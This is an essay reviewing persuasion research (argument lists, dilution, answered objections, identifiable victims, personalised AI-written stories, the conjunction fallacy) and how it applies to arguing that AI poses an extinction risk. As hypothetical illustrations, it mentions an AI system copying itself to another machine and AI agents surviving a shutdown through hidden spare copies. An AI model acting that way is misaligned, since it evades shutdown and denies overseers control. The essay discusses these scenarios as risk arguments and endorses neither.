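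The averages are poor predictions of what will happen in any one case. O'Keefe and Hoeken therefore calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in similar new experiments. The interval for strong versus weak arguments runs from −0.17 to 0.97 SD, so the "strong" version will sometimes do worse. The interval for the amount of evidence runs from 0.08 to 0.86 SD. Only one other choice among the 30 had an interval that excluded zero. A campaigner would be unwise to rely on an average without testing the leaflet before a large print run.

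Argument quality matters most to readers who are thinking hard. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) describes a 1984 experiment in which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three strong arguments or nine specious ones for a new compulsory exam. Students who thought the exam would start the following year found the three strong arguments more persuasive. Those who thought it was ten years away were more persuaded by the nine specious ones, apparently because they took a long list as a sign of a good case.

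Many people think an AI catastrophe is at least as far off as that second exam. A long list of poor reasons might therefore impress casual listeners but put off people who read closely, including the researchers and officials a campaigner may most need to convince.

### When an extra reason weakens the case

Weak or irrelevant information can reduce the force of strong information, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Smith School of Business' *The Simple Way to Be More Persuasive* traces the idea to a 1981 study in which participants made less extreme judgements about a person when given irrelevant facts along with relevant ones.

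Weaver and colleagues looked for the same effect in real public campaigns. A US government health site listed ten reasons to stop smoking, from heart attacks to better-smelling clothes. The researchers showed some smokers the full list and others only its two strongest reasons. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who saw two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.36 on average, and those who saw ten rated it at 3.90. Yet when another group was asked to imagine designing the campaign, 88% recommended the list of ten.

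The difference among smokers is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for this kind of change, and only 34 smokers took part. A test of ten reasons to vote found a smaller difference in the same direction among 107 students. In a third test, about exercise, the shorter list did better only with people who enjoy thinking hard. About 5 to 7% of the students contacted for the second and third experiments replied, so these results need support from other evidence.

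*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four German experiments, each with between 118 and 173 people. Readers saw a strong reason for a project either alone or after three or four weaker ones, then gave their opinion on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Project | Strong reason alone | With clearly weak reasons | With moderate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | not tested | 4.22 |
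| Rerouting a railway | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| An annual health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Obermaier and Koch intended the extra reasons for the cultural centre to be weak, but readers rated them above the middle of the scale. In the health-check experiment, they chose both moderate and weak reasons in advance. The strong reason was that the check can detect heart disease early. The moderate reasons included dietary advice, and the weak ones included a chance to get out of the daily routine.

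Neither adding nor simple averaging explains these results. If readers added up the reasons, the weak ones would help a little. If they took the average, even the moderate ones would hurt, because students had rated them at about 3.35 out of 5 and the strong reason at 4.55. A version of the psychologist Norman Anderson's averaging model does fit, because it includes the opinion the reader started with:

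opinion after reading = (w × starting opinion + sum of the reasons' strengths) / (w + number of reasons)

Here w is the number of reasons that the starting opinion counts for. Suppose a reader starts at 2.5 and w is 3. The strong reason alone raises the reader's opinion to (7.5 + 4.55)/4, or 3.01. Adding the three moderate reasons raises it to 3.16. Adding the three weak ones instead, which students had rated at about 1.6, lowers it to 2.40. In this model a reason helps only if its strength exceeds the reader's current opinion, so a middling reason could raise a sceptic's opinion but lower that of someone who is half convinced. Obermaier and Koch did not test that prediction.

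The listener may also be judging the speaker. A post titled *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* points out that a very bad argument is evidence of bad judgement, so the speaker's best argument may have a flaw that the listener hasn't spotted. A very bad argument may also show that the speaker will use anything that might work. On this view, dilution is a reasonable response from a listener who can't check the claims personally, and few people can check claims about AI.

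Even good reasons can arouse this suspicion when there are many of them. In experiments reported in *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023), people who saw nine reasons to try a brand of iced coffee thought the writer more expert and more biased than people who saw three did. The two impressions largely cancelled out, and the groups were equally interested in trying the coffee. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) likewise reports that a longer list makes a speaker seem more expert and more intent on persuading. How many is too many depends on the setting. Catapano's participants became suspicious at around three reviews of a restaurant by one customer, but readers expect a book about human extinction to give more than three reasons.

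Adding a weak argument does not reliably dilute a strong one, though. *When Less is More* reports three experiments on this effect, with topics including AI regulation. The first found signs of dilution, but the second failed to replicate them. In the third, a weak argument reduced persuasion when it went against the reader's initial position.

The benefit of more evidence is consistent with dilution, because evidence can support a reason already on the list. Suppose a list of reasons why an off switch may fail includes the claim that an AI system could copy itself to another machine. A documented test in which a system did so would strengthen that reason. Adding the claim that firms will delay shutting down a useful system would introduce a new reason, and a reader who finds it weak may think less of the whole list.

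### Answering objections

The last two rows of O'Keefe's table show opposite effects. When O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled the same 107 experiments without separating answered from unanswered objections, the average effect was almost zero. *Testing a model of message sidedness* found the same ranking across 17 messages. Those that answered objections did best, followed by those that left objections out, and those that raised objections without answering them did worst.

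A writer who raises an objection without answering it gives readers a reason to reject the case, and they hear it from the person who should be best able to refute it. Answering the objection can remove a doubt that readers already had. For example, many people respond to the shutdown argument by asking why engineers couldn't cut the power. A writer can reply that this works only if the engineers know where every copy of the program is running. But the reply may also introduce the question to readers who would never have thought of it, which could be one reason why the average benefit of answering objections is small.

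In a very large test of arguments for charity, arguments that raised and addressed objections did slightly worse than those that ignored them.

### Ninety arguments for giving to charity

The test grew out of a competition that Eric Schwitzgebel describes in Nautilus' *This Philosophical Argument Convinced People to Give More to Charity*. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half of it to go to a charity, for an argument that would make research participants give away more of a surprise bonus. *Can Philosophy Make People Generous?* (2020) explains that they wanted an argument, not an appeal to pity or emotion. They received 90 entries, mostly from philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists.

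In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer tell readers that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind from trachoma, an infectious eye disease. They then ask how much readers would give to save their own child from this. Readers must supply the remaining premise, that a stranger's child matters too. The rules excluded emotional appeals, but it's hard to imagine a parent answering that question without emotion.

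*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* (Brodie, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with these entries. In the first, 2,161 people read either a control text or one of five promising arguments, then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give away. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more on average, the same increase that the story of Mamtha had produced. The winning argument's lead over two of the others was within the margin of error, so its wording may not be the best of the five.

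In the second experiment, 8,982 people each read one of the 90 arguments. The researchers had coded every argument for 20 features, and in a preliminary analysis they compared donations one feature at a time.

| Feature of the argument | Mean gift with it | Mean gift without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions children | $3.76 | $3.26 |
| Names a concrete benefit that about $10 would buy | $3.75 | $3.44 |
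| Says how much a small sum can do for poor people | $3.65 | $3.25 |
| Appeals to the views of experts | $3.47 | $3.39 |
| Raises and addresses counterarguments | $3.29 | $3.45 |
| Appeals to the reader's self-interest | $3.22 | $3.49 |

The first three features still predicted larger donations in the final analysis. An appeal to equality ranked first in the preliminary analysis, but only four arguments contained one, and the final paper lists the equivalence of persons among the less predictive features. The researchers did not control which features appeared together. An author who mentions children may also write more vividly, so adding a mention of children to a dull argument might not increase donations.

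The most successful of the 90 arguments contained eight of the ten features that had looked best, and its readers gave $4.88 on average. It moves from a child drowning in a nearby pond to children far away, attributes our indifference to distant people to our evolution in small groups, and compares the price of a mosquito net with that of a cappuccino. Only about 100 people read each argument, so the margin of error is about 50 cents either way, and the best result out of 90 is usually partly due to luck. Still, the winner was long and used capital letters, which shows that an argument needn't be short or understated to do well.

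That text borrows heavily from *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, an experiment in which 975 American adults could promise to donate part of a $100 prize they might win. People who saw no appeal promised $35.66 on average, compared with $41.83 for those who saw the argument and $45.51 for those who saw an emotional appeal with a picture of one child. The difference between the two appeals was not statistically significant, and showing people both was not significantly better than showing them one.

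The features that raised donations are hard to reproduce for existential risk. Nobody can honestly promise that $25 will reduce the risk of extinction by a given amount. The charity arguments also start from facts that few people dispute, such as the existence of child poverty, whereas someone writing about AI has to convince readers that the danger exists before asking them for anything.

### Eleven arguments about AI

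In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), AI Impacts describes an early, informal attempt to see whether short arguments could do this. Its four polls reached about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of 11 short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again. Ten of the texts were the arguments on AI Impacts' list. The other was a dummy with the same heading about a threat to humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music.

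In the first poll, a few counterarguments followed each argument, with no replies to them. For example, the argument that AI would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals was followed by the counterargument that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but don't clearly dominate them. After reading, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. If each person who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 polls.

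AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. This fits O'Keefe's finding that unanswered objections make a message less persuasive, though the effect looks much larger here. The counterarguments were among the last things people read before they answered, which may have given them more weight. But AI Impacts compared different polls rather than randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the polls could have contributed.

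The rise of 1.3 points may be noise rather than an effect of the arguments. Someone who thinks the risk is "maybe 10%, maybe 30%" could answer 15% the first time and 25% the second without having learned anything. Such noise moves about as many people up as down, so an effect of the arguments would appear as a difference between those two numbers. In the main poll, roughly 100 people went up and 75 went down. If movement in either direction were equally likely, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time.

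The answer format also affects the results. AI Impacts let some people type a number, gave others a slider and offered the rest buttons for ranges such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers most, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Buttons hide some changes and exaggerate others. A change from 6% to 24% isn't recorded at all, while a change from 24% to 26% counts as a move to the next range. The analysis also has to give each range a single value. For 5–25%, AI Impacts used something close to the geometric mean, which is about 11%, rather than the midpoint of 15%. People with buttons also gave lower estimates before they had read anything, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem reasonable.

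The text about music is the best check on these results. It ranked third from bottom for raising estimates of extinction risk but third from top for being compelling. People evidently rated something other than its bearing on extinction, such as whether they agreed with it or found it clear. One participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A campaigner who asks a focus group which leaflet is most convincing may therefore choose one that doesn't change people's minds.

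The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. Participants were told that typical experts put the risk at up to about 5%, but the median participant had started at 11%. As a commenter on the article pointed out, anyone who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. Quoting experts can thus backfire if their figure is lower than the audience's.

The arguments that raised estimates the most were about people misusing new power, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments in which machines become a rival species or pursue their own goals ranked lower. The first group may be easier to accept because readers don't have to believe in machines with goals. But only about 45 people read each text, so another poll could easily produce a different order.

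### Experts and a lecture audience

One might expect people who work on AI to respond more to a good argument, since they can follow the technical steps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four texts, which Field's survey software assigned at random:

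- an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why it is hard to give AI the right goals
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning about several technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the control

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect, and readers of all four reacted in much the same way. Readers rated Russell's essay the most plausible. When asked what they found implausible in their text, one expert wrote that it had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from trends on a graph.

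Field suggests that experts hold one of two stable outlooks, seeing AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that they may not be able to control, and that a short text can't change either outlook. This may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 SD or more, far larger than most messages produce. Asking the same people twice makes the test more sensitive, but hardly enough to detect an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 SD. Agreement with some statements also had little room to rise, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. And many participants did not know the field's basic concepts, so they had to understand the argument from less than five minutes of reading before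 they could be persuaded by it.

At an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, 29 of the 35 people who changed their estimates raised them, a far more lopsided result than in the AI Impacts polls. Kestin and Soares found that estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and three among those who had heard a great deal. Experts' estimates fell by an average of four points, though only two of the ten experts changed theirs. One would expect this pattern if the arguments themselves changed people's minds, because people who already know an argument have had the chance to take it into account.

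The event also spent far more time on objections and answers than on the talk itself. For instance, Greg Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. Perhaps the answers explain why this audience moved up while the readers of AI Impacts' unanswered counterarguments moved down, but the survey had no control group, so it can't confirm this. Respondents also answered in ranges, so moving up one range counted as a rise of 10 to 20 points.

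People raised their estimates and also became more confident in them. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose by 0.30 overall and by 0.80 among those who had known only a little. They may have come to understand the subject better, but an hour with a fluent speaker could also make someone more confident if they had never heard the other side's best reply.

### Conversations with an AI

Someone writing a leaflet or giving a lecture has to guess which step of an argument the audience will doubt, but in conversation people can say so. Researchers can now study many such conversations by using AI systems as the persuaders. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 91,000 conversations in which language models tried to change people's political opinions. They gave the models different instructions about how to persuade and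 measured how much opinions changed.

Models told to concentrate on information moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with about 8.3 for models simply told to persuade. Another AI model and professional fact-checkers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more of these claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain.

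Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited how much it could write. As with AI, human persuaders who made more checkable claims persuaded more.

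These results favour facts over storytelling as the explanation for the AI's success. The number of claims accounts for much of the difference between the AI and the humans, which would be unexpected if the cause were empathy or an engaging style. But nobody randomly assigned the number of claims alone, and an AI that writes less also has less room for examples, explanations and polite attention to what the other person has said. The count also measures how many checkable claims the AI made, whether or not they were true.

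Making many claims works in conversation with an AI, even though a list of ten reasons can do worse than a list of two. Many of the claims are probably evidence for a few main reasons, and more evidence generally helps. An AI can also choose claims that answer the objection a person has just raised and drop a point that isn't working, while a printed list shows every reader its weak items. These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require an experiment that gave people the same claims either as a fixed text or in a conversation.

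A conversation about existential risk would also draw on different material. Someone arguing about taxes or housing can cite many checkable figures, but much of the case about AI consists of predictions that nobody can check yet. The persuader could cite many test results, incidents and statements by developers, and the other person could accept them all and still doubt that they have anything to do with extinction.

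## Short cases, identifiable victims and stories about oneself

Some AI incidents have harmed particular people, and a speaker can describe one of those people instead of listing figures. Charities have done this for decades. In 1987 a child known as "Baby Jessica" fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect: people do more for one particular person in need than for many they know only as a number.

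Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, attribute the effect mainly to feeling. A specific person arouses sympathy at once, while a number prompts people to calculate. They say the effect may also arise because people care more about the share of a group they can save than about the absolute number. Baby Jessica was a group of one, so rescuing her saved the whole group. *Compassion Fade* adds that people form a stronger impression of an individual than of a crowd because they see only the individual as a coherent whole. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, include picturing the victim as one of the steps that lead to a donation.

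These explanations overlap with the broader ideas of vividness and psychological distance. Readers can picture a concrete case more clearly, and it may also make an event feel less remote in time, place, likelihood or relation to themselves.

### One girl or three million children

Deborah Small and George Loewenstein's 2003 paper, *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested the effect with almost no information about the victim. In one experiment, participants who had kept their money could give part of it to others who had lost theirs and were known only by number. They gave more if the recipient's number had already been drawn than if the draw was still to come. In another, people received a request to help build a house for a poor family. They gave more when told that the charity had already selected the family than when told that it would do so later, although neither request named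 the family. Vividness can't explain these results, because neither experiment gave people anyone to picture.

The psychologists Kogut and Ritov asked people for money to treat either one sick child or a group of eight, at the same total cost. People felt the most distress and gave the most money when the appeal showed a single child's name and face.

In the best-known experiments, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then handed them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had figures about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others had a picture and short description of one girl. The table gives the average donations in the first and third of their four experiments.

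| What people read before deciding | First experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The figures | $1.17 | $1.14 |
| The girl | $2.83 | $2.38 |
| The girl and the figures | not tested | $1.43 |
| A lesson on the identifiable victim effect, then the figures | $1.26 | not tested |
| The same lesson, then the girl | $1.36 | not tested |

People who saw both the girl and the figures gave almost a dollar less than those who saw only the girl. The lesson halved what people gave to the girl but hardly changed what they gave in response to the figures. In the fourth experiment, people who had just done some arithmetic gave the girl less than people who had just answered questions about their feelings. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating sympathy for large numbers of people.

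If that is right, someone who opens a talk on AI with one person's story and then moves on to probabilities may lose much of what the story gained. But the first experiment had only about 30 people in each group, and the difference between the effects of the girl's story and the figures was suspiciously large, at nearly 0.9 SD. Readers of the story also didn't report significantly stronger feelings than readers of the figures, although the theory depends on feelings.

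### Larger experiments find little or nothing

*The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found an average correlation of 0.05, or about 0.1 SD. The effect appeared mainly under narrow conditions, for example when the appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little blame for the need. One of the studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the studies and corrected for unpublished studies that found no effect, the average fell to 0.002.

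Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the girl and the figures. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. The type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%, compared with about 6% in the original experiment. The comparison of one child with eight also failed to replicate. In a repeat with 1,835 Americans, participants said they would give about the same to either, though their donations were hypothetical.

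Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, describe studies in which identifying a victim didn't increase the amount people offered to give. In the first, people imagined a request to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children at a kindergarten. Those who also saw a picture of one of the children offered $64 on average, and those who saw no picture offered $73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then added a name, Laura, and a few lines about her family. People reported stronger feelings but didn't offer more money. In a later study, people who read a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer felt more but offered less than people who read about a hospital's work. All these donations were hypothetical, and they were for the whole group or cause, so the studies don't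 test an appeal to save one child.

The identifiable victim effect has also failed outside studies that use imaginary money. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that it did not hold up in field experiments. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference in emotion, helping or support for policies.

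Researchers also disagree about whether people help less as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, found that they do, but *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) found the opposite in real online donations.

None of this contradicts the result for Mamtha's story, because no group in that experiment read a plain description of the same problem. Any increase in donations from focusing on a single victim is probably too small to plan a campaign around. The effect on feelings looks somewhat more reliable, and a message about existential risk is often meant to change how worried people are before any request for money.

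### A risk without victims

Human extinction has no past victims and would leave no survivors to tell the story. Opponents of nuclear weapons can invite a survivor of Hiroshima to speak, but that person lived through the destruction of a city, and other people were left to rebuild it.

The two explanations for the identifiable victim effect make opposite predictions about extinction. If people respond to the share of a group that is in danger, extinction should move them more than anything else, because the share is 100%. If they respond to a particular person they can picture, extinction should hardly move them. In the polls, many voters call extinction likely but few rank AI among their main concerns. These results fit the second prediction better, though they have other possible explanations.

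A speaker can instead describe someone harmed by AI on a smaller scale, or an invented person in the future. Tabi Ward tried both in an honours thesis, which Ward's co-researchers describe in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The researchers wrote short stories about risks including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

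Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after stories about individuals. A p-value of 0.016 in a sample of this size implies a difference of roughly 0.1 SD, about the same as the uncorrected average effect for charity appeals.

The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, but they describe the stories about individuals as more vivid in the text and less vivid in the figure caption. The statistics support the text. In the analysis, 1 stands for an individual victim and 2 for statistical victims, and moving from 1 to 2 changed concern by −0.06 in total, of which −0.04 went through vividness. If more vivid stories raise concern, the minus sign means the statistical versions were less vivid. The caption, which uses the codes 0 and 1, is probably mislabelled.

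The write-up also calls the effect "fully mediated" by vividness, which is too strong. The estimated effect that did not go through vividness, −0.02, was not statistically significant, but its standard error was 0.03, so the true value could easily be as large as the part that did.

The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. This suggests that a story about an invented victim can be compelling, but a nerve agent is also more frightening than a deepfake, so the subject may have mattered more than the setting. Readers who become more concerned about deepfakes or chatbots also won't necessarily think extinction is more likely.

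### Making the reader the main character

A speaker who has no victim to show can still ask listeners to imagine the event happening to them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that people use to write a story about how some future event might affect their own lives. The system adapts the story to each person.

Participants first fill in a form about their circumstances, which the system turns into a short profile. Four AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then use this profile. Suppose the event is a cyberattack on satellites and the participant is a nurse who drives to work and pays for everything by phone.

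1. The Initializer writes how the event begins for this person. The nurse's navigation might freeze on the way to a night shift.
2. The Predictor works out the consequences. The nurse might arrive late and then be unable to buy petrol.
3. The Storyteller joins the beginning and the consequences into a plot.
4. The Autocompleter reads the profile, the plot and whatever the participant has written so far, and suggests the next few words whenever the participant pauses.

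The nurse sees only the opening and the suggestions, and writes the rest in six or seven minutes. The nurse can press Tab to accept a suggestion, or ignore it. In early trials the Autocompleter sometimes finished a phrase such as "I was" with an emotion the writer didn't feel. People objected, so the researchers told it to leave thoughts and feelings to the writer. In the finished stories, the AI mostly supplied physical detail, with words like "street" and "kitchen", while participants supplied words like "worried" and "panic".

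The researchers tested the system in two randomised experiments. In the first, with 1,007 American adults, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the second, with 894, they wrote about a satellite attack. Each experiment also had two control groups. One read an expert-written vignette on the same topic, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second control tests whether the effect comes merely from writing with an AI.

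Everyone then rated how close the issue felt, for example whether they could imagine it affecting them and whether it seemed relevant to their lives. They also answered questions about policy. The table shows the As-If Machine's lead over each control group, in standard deviations (SD), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment and control group | Psychological closeness | Policy attitudes |
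|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against the vignette | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
| Satellite attack, against the vignette | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Satellite attack, against unrelated writing | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

The effects on closeness were large and almost identical in the two experiments. They came mainly from the lower end of the scale, so fewer people felt that the issue had nothing to do with them. People who disliked AI responded as much as people who liked it, which matters if the story is about AI.

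The satellite experiment gives the fairer comparison with a vignette. Its vignette, taken from a NATO workshop, described the everyday consequences of the same kind of attack. The science funding vignette told of a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, which is good news about someone else. The participants' own stories were bad news about themselves, so the gap between them and the vignette may have little to do with personalisation. Even in the satellite experiment, the system differed from the vignette in several ways, since participants wrote instead of reading and the story was about them. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

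### Why support moved for satellites and hardly for science

Participants who had written about a satellite attack rated the personal importance of satellite security at 83 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 72 for those who had read the vignette. The participants who wrote were also more willing to spend money on satellite security and to vote against a candidate who had cut its funding. Views on science funding barely changed.

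Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's opinions were already more settled on science funding than on satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the differences between people's views on it. The results for people who knew little about each issue also support this view. Compared with the vignette, the system raised support for science funding by 0.32 SD among people who rated their familiarity with it at 1 or 2 out of 7, and had no effect among everyone else. For satellite security the corresponding figures were 0.68 and 0.47 SD, but that difference could be chance, and the researchers could confirm a larger effect among unfamiliar people only when they compared the system with unrelated writing.

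AI is now a familiar subject, and American liberals and conservatives increasingly disagree about it, so a personalised story about AI might change opinions no more than the one about science funding did. Opinions about extinction may be less settled, since poll results vary so much with the wording of the question.

### Does closeness change the opinion?

The researchers tried to work out how the stories had changed people's views with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the routes it might have taken. They combined the two experiments and compared the As-If Machine with the vignettes. The system raised closeness by 0.37 SD. Among people in the same group, each extra SD of closeness went with a rise of 0.42 SD in support for the policy. Multiplying the two gives the route through closeness:

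0.37 × 0.42 ≈ 0.15 SD

A second route, from closeness through transportation (absorption in the story) to attitudes, accounted for 0.05 SD of the effect. The route through transportation alone accounted for none. Together, the routes explained 59% of the effect, and closeness alone accounted for about three-quarters of that 59%.

The 0.37 is a causal effect because chance decided who used the system, but the 0.42 is only a correlation. Someone who relies on a phone for everything may both find a satellite attack easy to imagine and want the government to prevent it, even if neither opinion causes the other. Deciding that satellites deserve protection could also lead someone to report that they feel relevant. Participants answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, so we can't tell which opinion came first. Some of the questions also overlap, because rating an issue as relevant to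 one's life is close to rating it as personally important.

The control groups are another reason for doubt. Subtracting one row of the table from another shows that the vignettes alone raised closeness by about 0.45 and 0.5 SD compared with unrelated writing. If closeness worked as the analysis suggests, support should have risen by roughly 0.2 SD in each experiment. It fell by 0.06 SD for science funding and rose by 0.12 SD for satellites, and neither change is clearly different from zero. Perhaps closeness matters only when the story also shows what a policy would prevent, which the story of the cured girl did not. To find out, researchers would have to change closeness and little else, for instance by setting the same attack in the reader's own town or in a distant one. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reduce psychological distance had inconsistent effects on attitudes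 and behaviour.

### From a satellite attack to extinction

People survive a long wait for a doctor or a day without card payments and can describe the whole experience, but a first-person story about extinction has to stop before the event is over. The system also worked partly by showing people something already present in their lives. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the comments on what had been effective were about everyday services that depend on satellites, such as payments. Extinction isn't already part of people's daily lives in this way, so a writer can't point to it there.

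The experiments also didn't address the most important doubt, which is whether AI could kill everyone. Many listeners doubt that it could, whereas most people accept that hackers could attack a satellite. Likelihood is one part of psychological distance, but neither closeness scale measured it, so a person could score high on both and still think the event would never happen. Extra detail may increase that doubt. The 14-month wait made the problem feel more real to some participants, but others refused to believe it. Implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite stories, one of which a participant called "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

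A writer could avoid the impossible ending by covering only the months before it, when an AI system out of human control might disrupt payments, hospitals and the power supply. Such a story would be similar enough to the satellite one that it might well make the danger feel near. But in both experiments, some participants complained that the story had kept them focused on their own predicament instead of its policy causes. After seven minutes of imagining a week without money or electricity, a reader may want safer banks and a generator but have no new opinion about how companies should develop AI.

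## Detailed scenarios of how a catastrophe could unfold

Someone who has imagined a week without money or electricity still doesn't know how an AI system could get from there to killing everyone. A scenario is meant to explain how. In one scenario, AI agents at freight firms survive a shutdown because they have kept spare copies of themselves. Naming the firm, describing the engineer who overlooked the copies and setting the shutdown on a holiday weekend would make the story more gripping and easier to picture. It would also make the scenario less likely to come true, because those details would have to be right as well.

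### Why a longer forecast can seem more likely

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either of them is to happen at all. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every flood caused by an earthquake is a flood, so an earthquake that causes a flood can't be more likely than a flood. People who judge the combination more likely commit the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) documented it in dozens of problems. The most famous describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. In one version, 85% of respondents thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

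In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also asked 245 Canadian students and 115 participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some people saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause. The percentages are geometric means of their estimates.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
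|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The students judged the flood and the forecasters judged the break in relations, so professional experience didn't prevent the error. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. Readers of a scenario also see only one version, without the shorter forecast beside it.

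Some details do more than others to make a scenario seem likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible findings by how likely they were. The students ranked "killed one of his employees" higher when the statement continued "to prevent him from talking to the police". According to Tversky and Kahneman, adding a cause has this effect when the cause explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to the reader unprompted. A good scenario writer looks for such causes.

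Critics of these experiments have argued that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case preferring the richer description is no mistake. That can't be the whole explanation, because most students still made the error when choosing between bets on rolls of a die. But the error is easier to reduce than the Linda problem suggests. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that fewer people made it when they could earn money for the right answer, and far fewer when they could discuss the problem with others. Someone reading a scenario alone has no such reward and nobody to discuss it with.

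In his forum post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the lesson to predictions about technology, asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. His later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a detailed story of its own.

### Imagining and explaining

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even if people don't explain why it would happen. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Asking some students to also explain the result they imagined made no further difference.

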